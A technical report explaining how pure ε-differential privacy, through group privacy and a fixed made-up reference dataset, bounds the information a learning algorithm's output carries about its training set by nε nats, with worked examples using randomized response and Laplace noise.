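# How pure differential privacy bounds the information a learning algorithm's output carries about its training set

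## Background: random learning algorithms, privacy and measures of information

Pure differential privacy is a mathematical condition on algorithms that compute with people's records. It limits how much any one record can change the probability of any possible output. Four computer scientists introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in statistical databases. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) lists Google's Chrome browser, Apple's iOS 11 and a US Census Bureau mapping project among the systems that use it in some form. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has issued guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees.

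Pure differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a learning algorithm's output, and therefore how much all n records together can affect it. This bounds the amount of information a trained model can carry about its training data.

### Learning algorithms as random maps

A learning algorithm reads a training set s of n records and releases an output W. The output might be the weights of a neural network, the coefficients of a regression, or a single number such as an average. Most modern learning algorithms use random numbers to set initial weights, shuffle the records or add noise, so two runs on the same records can produce different outputs. The training set therefore determines a probability distribution P_s over outputs. For a set A of possible outputs (an "event"), P_s(A) is the probability that W lands in A when the algorithm runs on s. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben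 and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, model a learning algorithm this way, as a Markov kernel, which is a rule that assigns a probability distribution to every input.

The output depends on two sources of randomness. The first is the algorithm's random choices, which P_s describes for a fixed dataset s. The second is the random selection of records for the training set. S denotes the training set as a random draw from some population, and s denotes a particular value of S.

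### The definition of pure differential privacy

Call two datasets neighbours if they have the same size and differ in exactly one record. An algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy, or ε-DP, for a positive number ε if

P_s(A) ≤ e^ε × P_t(A)

for every event A and every pair of neighbouring datasets s and t. Since s and t can trade places, the inequality holds in both directions, and the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that range runs from 0.905 to 1.105, so replacing one person's record moves no probability by more than about a tenth of its value. At ε = 1 it runs from 0.37 to 2.72.

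*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the condition under the name ε-indistinguishability. Michael Schroeder suggested the present name slightly later. In the journal version (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), two datasets are instead neighbours if one contains one more record than the other. An algorithm that is ε-DP for such additions and removals is 2ε-DP for replacements, because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. Anyone using a published ε in a formula should therefore check which convention it follows. This report uses the 2006 convention, in which neighbours have equal size, unless it says otherwise.

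The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including datasets that no population would produce, and its probabilities are only over the algorithm's randomness. It therefore holds regardless of where the data come from. This will matter later, because it lets us compare the real training set with an invented one.

A deterministic learner can satisfy pure differential privacy only if it ignores its data, giving the same output for every dataset of a given size. If it gives different outputs on two datasets s and t of the same size, we can turn s into t by replacing one record at a time, and the output must change at some step. The datasets just before and after that step are neighbours. The event that the output equals the learner's answer on the first neighbour has probability 1 on that dataset and 0 on the other. Privacy would therefore require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is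 false for every finite ε.

Randomness alone does not guarantee privacy either. Dwork and colleagues consider an algorithm that picks one of the n records at random and publishes it together with its position. If one record is replaced, the algorithm still picks some other record with probability (n − 1)/n, and the output is then unaffected. The usual statistical distance between the two output distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, is therefore only 1/n. Yet every run publishes someone's entire record. The ratio of the probabilities reflects this exposure. It is infinite, because the published record has probability 1/n on the real dataset and probability zero on the neighbouring dataset that lacks it. In the journal version, Dwork and colleagues describe a similar algorithm, which publishes a random subsample, as a "lottery" that sacrifices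 a few individuals on every run.

### One-bit randomized response

The simplest algorithm that satisfies ε-DP, randomized response, is about forty years older than the definition. Survey researchers who ask about embarrassing or illegal conduct get evasive answers, so in 1965 Warner proposed, in *Randomized Response*, letting respondents randomize what they say. No single answer then reveals for certain whether the respondent engages in the conduct, but the researcher can still estimate the share of the population that does.

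In the modern form of randomized response, each person holds one secret bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and reports the true bit with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite bit otherwise. For a dataset of one person and ε = 1, a report of 1 has probability 0.731 if the true bit is 1 and 0.269 if it is 0. The ratio of these probabilities is e, or about 2.718. For a report of 0, the ratio is 1/e. These are the largest and smallest ratios that 1-DP permits.

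When n people randomize their bits independently, the output is a list of n noisy bits. Changing one person's bit changes only that person's factor in the probability, so the whole list is still ε-DP. Dwork and colleagues give an unbiased estimate of the number of true 1s. At ε = 1, it adds 1.58 for each reported 1 and −0.58 for each reported 0, and for 10,000 people its standard deviation is about 96.

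A central curator can release a far more accurate count with the same ε. The curator counts the true 1s and adds a single draw of Laplace noise, whose density falls off as e^(−ε|y|) on both sides of zero. Replacing one record shifts the count by at most 1, which changes the density of any released value by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the standard deviation of the error is about 1.4, whatever the number of people. An algorithm that releases 10,000 noisy bits can therefore have the same ε as one that releases a single fairly accurate number, so ε alone can at most limit how much an output reveals about the dataset, not determine it.

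### Log-likelihood ratio, KL divergence and mutual information

To say what that limit is, one needs a way to measure how far apart two output distributions lie. Start with a single output w. The log-likelihood ratio between P_s and P_t at w is

ln [ P_s(w) / P_t(w) ],

with densities in place of probabilities when the output is continuous. It is positive if w is more probable under s, negative if w is more probable under t, and zero if w does nothing to tell them apart. In the one-person survey at ε = 1, comparing a true bit of 1 with a true bit of 0, a report of "1" has log-likelihood ratio ln(0.731/0.269) = 1 and a report of "0" has −1. In this language ε-DP has a very short statement, and it is the one the 2006 paper used: between neighbouring datasets, the log-likelihood ratio of every output lies between −ε and ε.

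The quantity also measures evidence. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees w adds its log-likelihood ratio to their prior log-odds. Someone who gave even odds that the respondent's bit was 1 moves to 73 per cent after a report of "1", and someone who started at 10 per cent moves to 23 per cent. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, describe the guarantee as meaning that no output can shift the log-odds by more than ε.

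The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio over outputs drawn from the first distribution:

KL(P_s ‖ P_t) = average of ln [ P_s(W) / P_t(W) ], with W drawn from P_s.

For the one-person survey the average is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × (−1) = 0.462. This is well below 1 because more than a quarter of the reports are false, and those contribute −1. For general ε the same sum gives ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), and Cuff and Yu state that no two distributions whose log-likelihood ratios stay between −ε and ε have a larger KL divergence.

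KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions coincide. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense because the order of the two distributions matters. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, one fair and one that lands only on even numbers, each equally often. Every number the even-only die can show is twice as probable on that die as on the fair one, so the divergence of the even-only die from the fair die is ln 2, or 0.693. In the other order the divergence is infinite, because the fair die sometimes shows a 3, which proves that it is not the even-only die. Under ε-DP, the divergence between the output distributions of neighbouring datasets cannot be infinite in this way, because any output that is possible on one dataset must be possible on the other.

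The third measure brings in the randomness of the training set. Draw S from its population, run the algorithm, and look at W without knowing S. Its distribution is the average of P_S over all the training sets that might have come up, the marginal distribution P_W. The mutual information between output and training set is the average KL divergence from the one to the other:

I(W;S) = average over S of KL(P_S ‖ P_W).

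Mutual information measures how much better, on average, one can predict the output by knowing the training set. It is symmetric, so it also measures how much better one can predict the training set by knowing the output. A learner that ignores its data has P_S = P_W and mutual information zero. At the other extreme, an algorithm that publishes its whole training set of n independent fair bits has mutual information n ln 2, or about 0.693 per record.

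Mutual information depends on the population as well as on the algorithm. If everyone in the population had the same bit, S would be known in advance and I(W;S) would be zero, even for the algorithm that publishes everything. Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm alone, so a bound that follows only from ε-DP must hold for every population. Cuff and Yu criticize some earlier work for overlooking this difference between mutual information and differential privacy.

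All of these numbers are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, while base-2 logarithms give bits. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so the survey's 0.462 nats are about 0.667 bits. Nats are convenient here because the privacy guarantee uses the factor e^ε, whose natural logarithm is ε.

### From one record to the whole training set

The definition of ε-DP compares datasets that differ in only one record. Cuff and Yu point out that this assumes an attacker who already knows n − 1 of the records and wants to learn the last. They prove that, for any distribution of the data, the output of an ε-DP algorithm carries at most ε nats of information about one record, given all the others.

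Adding up the information the output carries about each record, given all the others, can greatly understate what it reveals about the whole training set when records are related. Suppose 25 survey respondents all share the same bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any 24 of the records determine the remaining one, so the output adds nothing about it, and the sum is zero. But an outsider who knows only that the bits agree can take a majority vote over the 25 noisy reports and, at ε = 1, recover the common bit, and with it the whole training set, more than 99% of the time.

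ε-DP also does not aim to keep an output uninformative about people in general. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study that finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease. A reader who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at high risk, and would have done so even if she had not taken part. Such studies are meant to produce general findings like this one. These findings also count towards what W reveals about the training set, because W depends only on those n records and the algorithm's coin flips.

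An ε-DP guarantee about one record also limits what the output W reveals about all n records. W carries at most nε nats of information about the training set, for any population and any dependence between records. For 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the bound is 100 nats, or about 144 bits. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive it in two steps. They first show that, by group privacy, replacing k records changes output probabilities by a factor of at most e^(kε). They then compare the real training set with a made-up reference dataset, fixed without looking at the real one.

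## From one changed record to n changed records

Although ε-DP directly constrains an algorithm's behaviour only on neighbouring datasets, it also limits how much that behaviour can differ between any two datasets of the same size, because changing one record at a time turns the first into the second.

### A chain of neighbouring datasets

Let s and t be datasets of n records each, and let k be their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. We can turn s into t in k steps by going through those positions in order and replacing each record in s with the one t has there. If five survey respondents have the bits 01100 in s and 11010 in t, the distance is 3 and the steps form the chain 01100, 11100, 11000, 11010.

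Let P_0 = P_s, P_1, P_2, …, P_k = P_t be the output distributions on the successive datasets. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so for every event A

P_0(A) ≤ e^ε × P_1(A), P_1(A) ≤ e^ε × P_2(A), …, P_(k−1)(A) ≤ e^ε × P_k(A).

Put the second inequality into the first, the third into the result, and so on. Every step contributes one more factor e^ε, and at the end of the chain

P_s(A) ≤ e^(kε) × P_t(A).

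This is called group privacy, and *Make Up Your Mind* (2016) attributes it to the same 2006 paper that introduced the definition. Vadhan's *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) proves it with the same chain, which cryptographers call a hybrid argument. It also explains that the definition uses e^ε, where 1 + ε might look more natural, because powers of e are easier to multiply.

Two datasets of size n differ in at most n records, so the probabilities of any output event on the two are within a factor of e^(nε) of each other. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.1 for one changed record, 2.7 for 10, about 22,000 for 100 and 2.7 × 10^43 for 1,000.

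Bailie and Gong (2023), in *Differential Privacy*, describe the same fact geometrically. They measure the distance between two output distributions P and Q by the largest absolute value of ln [P(A)/Q(A)] over all events A. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the first and last distributions in a chain is at most the sum of the steps between them, or kε for k steps of at most ε each. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this bound to a person who has one record in each of several databases, which release their outputs independently, each with its own ε. Changing all of that person's records changes the joint output probabilities by a factor of at most e raised to the sum of the separate ε's.

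The argument works only if the privacy guarantee covers every intermediate dataset. Suppose a statistical agency publishes the exact number of yes answers and promises ε-DP only among datasets with that total. Changing one answer changes the total, so no two of these datasets are neighbours, and the guarantee constrains nothing. Bailie and Gong call datasets with no chain between them unconnected. Datasets of different sizes are also unconnected when neighbours must have equal size, so the guarantee does not hide n. Under the add-or-remove convention, which *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) uses, each replacement takes two steps, so k replacements give a factor of up to e^(2kε). The guarantee must also be pure, because an allowance δ at every step would accumulate until the bound no longer limited anything.

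The exponent is ε times the number of records that differ, which can be far smaller than n. Suppose 50 per cent of one population would answer yes to a question, and 51 per cent of another. We can draw a sample of n people from each population using the same random numbers. Person i gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the first sample records a yes if it is below 0.50, the second if it is below 0.51. The two samples then differ in about 1 per cent of their records, so the bound on the ratio of their output probabilities is typically about e^(0.01nε). Lalanne, Garivier and Gribonval (2022), in *On the Statistical Complexity of Estimation and Testing under Privacy Constraints*, use this pairing to show that an ε-DP algorithm cannot estimate every proportion with a mean squared error below a constant times 1/(nε)².

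### From events to individual outputs

Group privacy applies to events, while the log-likelihood ratio concerns a single output w. If the algorithm has finitely or countably many possible outputs, applying the group privacy inequality to the event A that the output is w gives P_s(w) ≤ e^(kε) × P_t(w).

Applying the inequality to a single output fails when outputs are continuous. A count with Laplace noise equals any particular real number with probability zero, so the inequality only gives 0 ≤ 0. The relevant quantity is then the ratio of densities, and bounding it requires applying the inequality to events of positive probability.

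First, P_s and P_t have the same events of probability zero. If P_t(A) = 0, group privacy gives P_s(A) ≤ e^(kε) × 0 = 0, and the same holds with s and t exchanged. By a standard result of measure theory, the Radon–Nikodym theorem, P_s then has a density f with respect to P_t. This is a non-negative function of the output for which

P_s(A) = ∫_A f(w) dP_t(w)

for every event A. When both distributions have ordinary densities, f(w) is just their ratio P_s(w)/P_t(w), so ln f(w) is the log-likelihood ratio.

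Next, let B be the set of outputs at which f is greater than e^(kε). Suppose B had positive probability under P_t. Since f exceeds e^(kε) everywhere on B, integrating it over B would give

P_s(B) > e^(kε) × P_t(B),

which contradicts group privacy. So P_t(B) = 0, and therefore P_s(B) = 0 as well. The same argument with s and t exchanged shows that the set where f is less than e^(−kε) also has probability zero. Outside these two sets,

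−kε ≤ ln [ P_s(w) / P_t(w) ] ≤ kε.

Such a bound holds almost surely, meaning with probability 1. It needs this qualification because a density is not unique at single points. In the Laplace example, one could set f to a million at w = 0.5 without changing any probability, since the output has zero probability of being exactly 0.5. One can also remove such values, so for a fixed pair of datasets there is always a version of f that obeys the bound at every output. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use group privacy in this almost-sure form, with k replaced by n.

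"Almost surely" is much stronger than "with overwhelming probability". If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 is added to a count, changing one record shifts the count by at most 1, and the log-likelihood ratio between the two output distributions exceeds 1 only for outputs about ten standard deviations from the true count. Such outputs occur less than once in 10^22 runs, but their probability is positive, so the algorithm is not 1-DP. Because the ratio grows without bound in the tails, the algorithm is not ε-DP for any finite ε.

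Conversely, integrating an almost-sure bound on f over an event gives the inequality for that event, so the bounds on outputs and on events are equivalent. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) states this equivalence for neighbouring datasets. Bailie and Gong conclude from the shared events of probability zero that an attacker can never rule out any dataset of the right size with certainty, whatever an ε-DP algorithm releases.

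### When the training set is random

So far, s and t have both been fixed datasets. In later arguments, t stays fixed but the training set S is drawn at random, which requires a technical condition.

For each value s, the density f_s(w) of P_s with respect to P_t may break the bound on a set of outputs of probability zero, and this set can differ from one s to another. The claim "ln f_S(W) is at most nε almost surely" concerns S and W together, so it makes sense only if the pairs (s, w) that break the bound form an event with a well-defined probability. It is enough for f_s(w) to be jointly measurable, which means roughly that it is regular enough as a function of s and w together to be averaged over both. The claim then follows, because given S = s, the probability that W breaks the bound is zero, and averaging this probability over all values of S still gives zero.

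Bailie and Gong impose a similar condition on the algorithm when the data are random. They require its output to be a jointly measurable function of the dataset and the algorithm's random seed. If the outputs are lists of real numbers, such as model weights, this condition is enough to construct a suitable density. The construction divides the space of outputs into boxes and repeatedly halves them. At each stage, it approximates f_s(w) by the ratio P_s(box)/P_t(box) for the box that contains w, or by 1 if the box has probability zero. Each ratio is jointly measurable, and it lies between e^(−nε) and e^(nε) because a box is an event. As the boxes shrink, the ratios converge to f_s(w) for almost every w, and the limit has both properties.

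This problem does not arise on a digital computer, where records and outputs have finitely many possible values, so every function of them is jointly measurable.

### An algorithm that reaches the bound

Multiplying n worst cases together often gives a bound that no real algorithm attains. Here it gives one that randomized response attains exactly.

Suppose n people randomize their bits independently. If every bit in the dataset is 0, the output "all zeros" requires all n people to report truthfully, which has probability [e^ε/(1 + e^ε)]^n. If every bit is 1, the same output requires all n to report falsely, which has probability [1/(1 + e^ε)]^n. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^(nε). For ten people at ε = 1, the probabilities are about 4.4 per cent and 2 in a million, and their ratio is e^10, or about 22,000.

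Turning the bits from 0 to 1 one after another divides the probability of "all zeros" by exactly e^ε each time, so each of the n inequalities in the chain is an equality for this output, and the combined bound is exact. Most outputs have less extreme likelihood ratios. If m of the n reports are zeros, the log-likelihood ratio is (2m − n)ε, because each report of 0 adds ε and each report of 1 subtracts ε. The average is therefore well below nε.

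For large n, the output "all zeros" is very rare even when every true bit is 0, but Bailie and Gong give an example in which common outputs attain the bound. The number of 1s is released with Laplace noise, and the same two datasets have true counts of 0 and n. The density at w is proportional to e^(−ε|w|) for the first dataset and to e^(−ε|w − n|) for the second. Every w at or below 0 is n further from n than from 0, so the ratio there is e^(nε). When the true count is 0, half of all runs give a value in this range. A smaller bound on the likelihood ratio would therefore need some assumption beyond ε-DP.

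### Odds about a dataset and odds about a person

An observer who sees the output w multiplies their odds of dataset s against dataset t by P_s(w)/P_t(w), so the bound on this ratio also limits the change in the odds. For any two datasets of size n, the odds change by a factor of at most e^(nε) in either direction. If the observer already knows every record but one, the remaining candidate datasets are neighbours, and the factor is at most e^ε.

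Kazan and colleagues illustrate the second case with a staff survey. A manager knows that every employee but one answered yes when asked whether they feel adequately supported, and thinks the remaining employee is equally likely to have answered yes or no. If the manager sees only noisy totals that satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the probability they assign to a no stays between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. For a prior probability p, the limits are p/(p + (1 − p)e^ε) and p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)). Kazan and colleagues also calculate the largest possible change over all priors, (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 24.5 at ε = 1, where the worst case is a move from 38 to 62 per cent.

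How much the output can change an outsider's odds about one record depends on what they know about the others. In the earlier example, 25 respondents all share the same bit. An outsider who knows only that the bits agree has to choose between 25 zeros and 25 ones. These two datasets differ in all 25 records, so at ε = 1 the outsider's odds about any single respondent can change by a factor of up to e^25.

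The factor e^ε applies again if the observer regards the records as independent. To find the probability of w given that record i has the value a, the observer averages P_s(w) over the possible values of the other records. Changing a to b changes each term in that average by a factor of at most e^ε. Because the records are independent, the weights in the average stay the same, so the whole average also changes by a factor of at most e^ε. When records are related, learning that record i is b also changes the weights, so this argument no longer holds.

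Vadhan gives an interpretation that also holds when records are related. He compares the probability an observer assigns to a dataset after seeing an output with the probability they would assign after seeing the same output if the algorithm had run without one person's true record. For any dataset, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The outsider in the example may still learn a respondent's bit, but would have learned nearly as much from the other 24 reports.

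Bailie and Gong extend the bound from datasets to hypotheses about the population, such as the share of people who smoke. For a dataset of n records, an observer's probability for any such hypothesis changes by a factor of at most e^(nε), whatever their prior and assumptions about how the data arose. Bailie and Gong acknowledge that these limits are wide when n is large, and recommend an exact calculation wherever the observer knows the algorithm well enough to do one.

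### Why ε can be small when nε is large

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe the aim of differential privacy as "learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population". Suppose, for example, that a million people answer a survey using randomized response with ε = 0.1. Then nε is 100,000, and each person reports the truth with probability 52.5 per cent. A single report is hardly better than a coin flip as evidence about the person who gave it. But the slight excess of true reports adds up over a million people, so the estimated share of people whose bit is 1 has a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

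The same contrast appears in statistical tests. Suppose an attacker tests whether the dataset is s rather than t, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The outputs that trigger the alarm form an event, so if s and t differ in k records, group privacy limits the chance of a correct alarm to 5 per cent times e^(kε), as Bailie and Gong point out. At ε = 0.1, this limit is 5.5 per cent for one record and 13.6 per cent for ten. From 30 records on, it exceeds 100 per cent and so no longer constrains the test.

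Reconstructing the whole dataset can be almost impossible even when e^(nε) is huge. Suppose 1,000 records are independent fair bits and an attacker tries to guess them from the output of a 0.1-DP algorithm. A lemma in *Lower Bounds for Private Graph Optimization Problems using Reconstruction Attacks* (2026) limits the chance of guessing any one bit to e^0.1/2, or about 55 per cent. The same reasoning bounds the chance of guessing all 1,000. If the algorithm ran on a fixed dataset unrelated to the real one, the attacker would guess every bit correctly with probability 2^(−1000). Running it on the real records can raise this probability by a factor of at most e^100. Since e^100 is about 10^43 and 2^(−1000) is about 10^(−301), the chance of a complete reconstruction remains below 10^(−257).

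A small nε would make the algorithm useless. Vadhan remarks that the definition stops being useful when ε is below 1/n. This follows from group privacy. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, nε is 0.1, so any event is at most about 10.5 per cent more probable on one dataset than on another, even if everyone answers yes in the first and nobody does in the second. At this ε, the Laplace noise added to a count has a standard deviation of about 14,000, while the true count is at most 1,000.

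## Choosing a reference dataset that does not depend on the training data

Group privacy compares the output distributions on two datasets. To measure how much the output depends on the real training set, we need something to compare P_S with, and the second dataset can supply it. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use a fictitious dataset. Before seeing any data, choose n made-up records, call them s', and let the reference distribution Q be the output distribution of the algorithm on s'. Whatever value s the real training set takes, it differs from s' in at most n records, so

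−nε ≤ ln [ P_s(w) / Q(w) ] ≤ nε

for almost every output w.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and an algorithm releases the number of yes answers with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. Let s' be a dataset of 1,000 people who all answer no, so Q is the Laplace distribution centred at zero. If 300 real people answer yes and the algorithm releases 290, the output is 290 away from the made-up count and 10 away from the real one. The log-likelihood ratio is 0.1 × (290 − 10) = 28, which is below the limit of 100.

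The argument uses only the fact that the algorithm has an output distribution on s', as it does on every dataset it accepts, so nobody has to run the algorithm on s'. The made-up records need not be realistic, and s' could be 1,000 copies of one invented person.

Q is a better reference than an arbitrary fixed distribution. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that KL divergence gives an empty guarantee if the reference assigns no probability to an output that the algorithm may release, even rarely. ε-DP rules this out for Q.

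### Why s' must not depend on S

Suppose s' were the real training set. Then Q would equal P_S, and the log-likelihood ratio would be zero at every output. This would be true of any algorithm, even one that publishes its whole training set. If the training set consists of 1,000 independent fair bits, that algorithm's output carries 693 nats of information about S, but the comparison with Q would give zero.

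*Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Private Algorithms for Discrete Data* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund, 2021) uses the fact that I(W;S) is at most the average of KL(P_S ‖ Q) over training sets, for any Q that stays the same as S varies. If Q varies with S, the inequality can fail, and in the example it would read 693 ≤ 0. Group privacy still holds when s' depends on S, because it holds for every pair of datasets, but a small divergence from such a reference is no longer evidence that the output reveals little about S.

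Weaker forms of dependence cause the same problem. Let s' be the neighbour of S obtained by setting the first person's bit to 0 and keeping everyone else's. For randomized response with 1,000 independent fair bits and ε = 1, the average divergence between the output distributions on S and s' is 0.23 nats, because only the first report can have a different distribution, but the mutual information is about 111 nats.

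A reordering of the training set S is not a valid reference dataset. A noisy count has the same output distribution on S as on the same records sorted, so the divergence is again zero, even though at ε = 1 a noisy count of 10,000 independent fair bits carries about 3.6 nats of information about them.

We also cannot build s' from a held-out part of S. In the earlier example, where all 25 respondents share the same bit, copying one real answer 25 times reproduces S exactly.

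Records from outside S can serve as s' if they are independent of S. A sample of other people may qualify, and the bound then holds for each value the sample might take. A 26th respondent who shares the common bit would not qualify, because that bit makes their record depend on S. A reference learned from S under a separate privacy guarantee can also be useful, but its dependence on S adds to the bound.

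### Staying where the privacy guarantee applies

The dataset s' can be unrealistic, but it must belong to the set of datasets for which the algorithm satisfies ε-DP. Suppose an algorithm releases the total income of n people, with Laplace noise scaled for incomes between 0 and $200,000. Replacing one such income with another changes the total by at most $200,000, so the noise keeps the log-likelihood ratio within ε. If s' contained an invented person with an income of $2 million, replacing an income of zero with theirs would change the total by ten times as much and could change the log-likelihood ratio by 10ε. This problem does not arise if the algorithm reduces every income above $200,000 to that limit before adding them up.

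The guarantee must also hold along some chain of neighbouring datasets from S to s'. Publishing exact totals can break every such chain because, as *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) notes, datasets that differ in one entry have different counts. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) studies this problem in the US census, where the constitution requires exact state population totals. The 2020 census algorithm added noise to all the data, then removed it from these totals and some other counts.

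A survey might publish the exact number of yes answers along with some noisy statistics. If s' contains 400 yes answers and S contains 412, every output on S includes the number 412. Such an output has probability zero under Q, so the log-likelihood ratio is infinite. Choosing an s' with 412 yes answers would avoid this, but s' would then depend on S.

If we compare only neighbours that share the published totals, there may be none, as in the earlier example of the statistical agency. Bailie and colleagues instead group together all datasets with the same totals. For every pair in a group, they directly bound the distance between output distributions by ε times the distance between the datasets. Publishing the totals then satisfies the bound with ε = 0, because they are constant within each group. If the bound also applied to pairs from different groups, publishing the totals would require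 an infinite ε.

With this form of guarantee, we can fix a reference dataset in advance for each possible total and use the one whose total matches that of S. Given the total, the rest of the output carries at most nε nats about S. The total itself adds further information, which is about 4.2 nats when it is the exact number of 1s among 1,000 independent fair bits.

This addition can be much larger than nε. Bailie and colleagues describe the extreme case in which the published totals determine the whole dataset. Every group then contains a single dataset, so an algorithm can publish all the records at ε = 0, where nε is also zero.

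The number of records is also an exact total of this kind, as Bailie and colleagues note, so using a reference dataset of n records requires n to be public, or at least fixed in advance. Suppose n is secret and equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. An algorithm that publishes only n satisfies the equal-size definition with ε = 0, but its output carries ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about the training set.

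### Settings, pretraining data and public features

A learning algorithm usually has settings, such as the number of training steps, the step size and the list of features. Comparing P_S with Q requires using the same settings for S and s', because a guarantee for each fixed choice of settings does not limit the difference between two runs with different settings.

Suppose an analyst tries many settings on S, picks the most accurate without any privacy protection, and then trains a model with an ε-DP algorithm. If the imagined run on s' uses the chosen settings, Q depends on S through that choice. If it uses settings fixed beforehand, Q is independent of S, but ε-DP no longer bounds the ratio. Top-coding, which caps a variable such as income, is a common case. Bailie and colleagues note that people usually set the cap after looking at the raw data. If the cap equals the highest income in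 S and the release includes the cap, the release reveals the top earner's income, however much noise the algorithm adds elsewhere.

The harm is limited if there are few settings to choose from. A choice among m settings carries at most ln m nats, and given the choice, the trained model carries at most nε more. For n = 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, picking one of 100 settings raises the bound from 100 nats to about 105. But an analyst who may select any subset of 10,000 features has 2^10,000 options, which adds 6,931 nats to the bound. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses a similar count to control analysis steps with few possible results.

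The analyst can avoid this extra term by fixing the settings in advance or tuning them on independent data. Another option is to tune them on S with a differentially private algorithm and add the two values of ε. If the tuning is 0.05-DP and the training is 0.1-DP, the whole procedure is 0.15-DP. The bound for 1,000 records is then 150 nats.

Data used before private training can also carry information about S into Q. Suppose a company trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on a set S of private emails with an ε-DP algorithm. The run on S and the imagined run on s' start from the same pretrained weights. These weights carry no information about S if the pretraining text is independent of the emails.

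But suppose that the pretraining text already contained the same emails, and that the model memorized them. In the extreme case, the fine-tuning algorithm ignores its data and returns the pretrained weights unchanged. It then satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, and P_S equals Q, although the released weights reveal the emails. In general, if D denotes the pretraining data,

I(W;S) ≤ I(D;S) + nε.

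The first term is zero if D and S are independent. If they are related, ε-DP limits only the information about S that fine-tuning adds to what D already contains.

In some applications, part of each record is public. For example, the features may be public and the labels secret, and the algorithm may satisfy ε-DP only with respect to changes in the labels. The reference dataset must then keep the real features and replace only the labels with made-up ones, because the guarantee does not cover datasets with different features. Q then depends on the features but, given the features, is independent of the real labels.

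The resulting bound covers only the labels, about which W carries at most nε nats of information given the features. An algorithm could publish every feature exactly, apply randomized response to the labels, and still satisfy this guarantee. If some feature determines the label, W adds no information about the labels for anyone who already has the features. The bound therefore does not limit how much someone without the features would learn from W.

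### Neighbours defined by adding or removing records

Under the add-or-remove convention, each replacement counts as two steps. If s' contains n made-up records and shares none with S, the bound on the log-likelihood ratio is therefore 2nε.

An algorithm can attain this factor of two. Suppose it releases two counts, the number of yes answers and the number of no answers, each with its own Laplace noise. Adding or removing one person changes one of the counts by 1, so noise with density proportional to e^(−ε|y|) gives ε-DP under this convention. Now compare n people who all answer yes with n people who all answer no. If the released yes count is at least n and the released no count is at most zero, each count contributes nε to the log-likelihood ratio, for a total of exactly 2nε.

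The empty dataset is a better reference. Removing all n records takes n steps, so the bound is nε again. In the example with two counts, Q is then the distribution of the noisy counts when there are no yes answers and no no answers. When n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, using the empty dataset instead of one with 1,000 made-up records lowers the bound from 200 nats to 100.

The empty dataset also works when n is secret, because it does not depend on the size of S. If S contains N records, where N is random, the log-likelihood ratio is at most Nε. The mutual information is then at most ε times the average of N. If the average is 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the output carries at most 100 nats about the training set, including its size.

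The empty dataset can serve as the reference only if the algorithm accepts it and the privacy guarantee covers it. An algorithm that divides by the number of records, or picks one at random, needs a rule for what to do when there are none. An iterative training algorithm could return the model's starting weights. If the guarantee requires at least one record, the reference can be a dataset containing a single made-up record. Adding that record to S and then removing the n real records takes n + 1 steps, which gives a bound of (n + 1)ε.

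### A made-up dataset or the marginal distribution

The marginal distribution P_W is another natural reference. It satisfies the independence condition because it is the same whichever training set was drawn, but it depends on the population, which is usually unknown.

P_W also gives the nε bound. With neighbours of equal size, group privacy says that P_s(A) ≤ e^(nε) × P_t(A) for every dataset t of n records. The left-hand side does not involve t, so averaging the right-hand side over the population gives

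P_s(A) ≤ e^(nε) × P_W(A).

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* proves that I(W;S) is at most nε without using a made-up dataset. The proof holds for every distribution of datasets, even if the records are not independent. For each output, at least one dataset must give that output a probability no higher than the average, and any other dataset can give it a probability at most e^(nε) times larger. The output's probability on any dataset is therefore at most e^(nε) times the average, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the bound on mutual information.

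P_W also does not always bring the individual log-likelihood ratios below nε. The same paper proves that, in the worst case over populations, the largest ratio between P_s and P_W is as large as the largest ratio between the output distributions on any two datasets. For example, if a population almost always produces t and very rarely produces s, then P_W is almost the same as P_t, so comparing P_s with P_W is almost the same as comparing P_s with P_t.

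Bailie and Gong relate the two references by showing that the density of P_W at any output is within a factor e^(dε) of the density on one fixed dataset. Here d is the largest distance from that dataset to any other that could have arisen and produced the output. These limits depend on which datasets the population can produce, but not on how often it produces each one.

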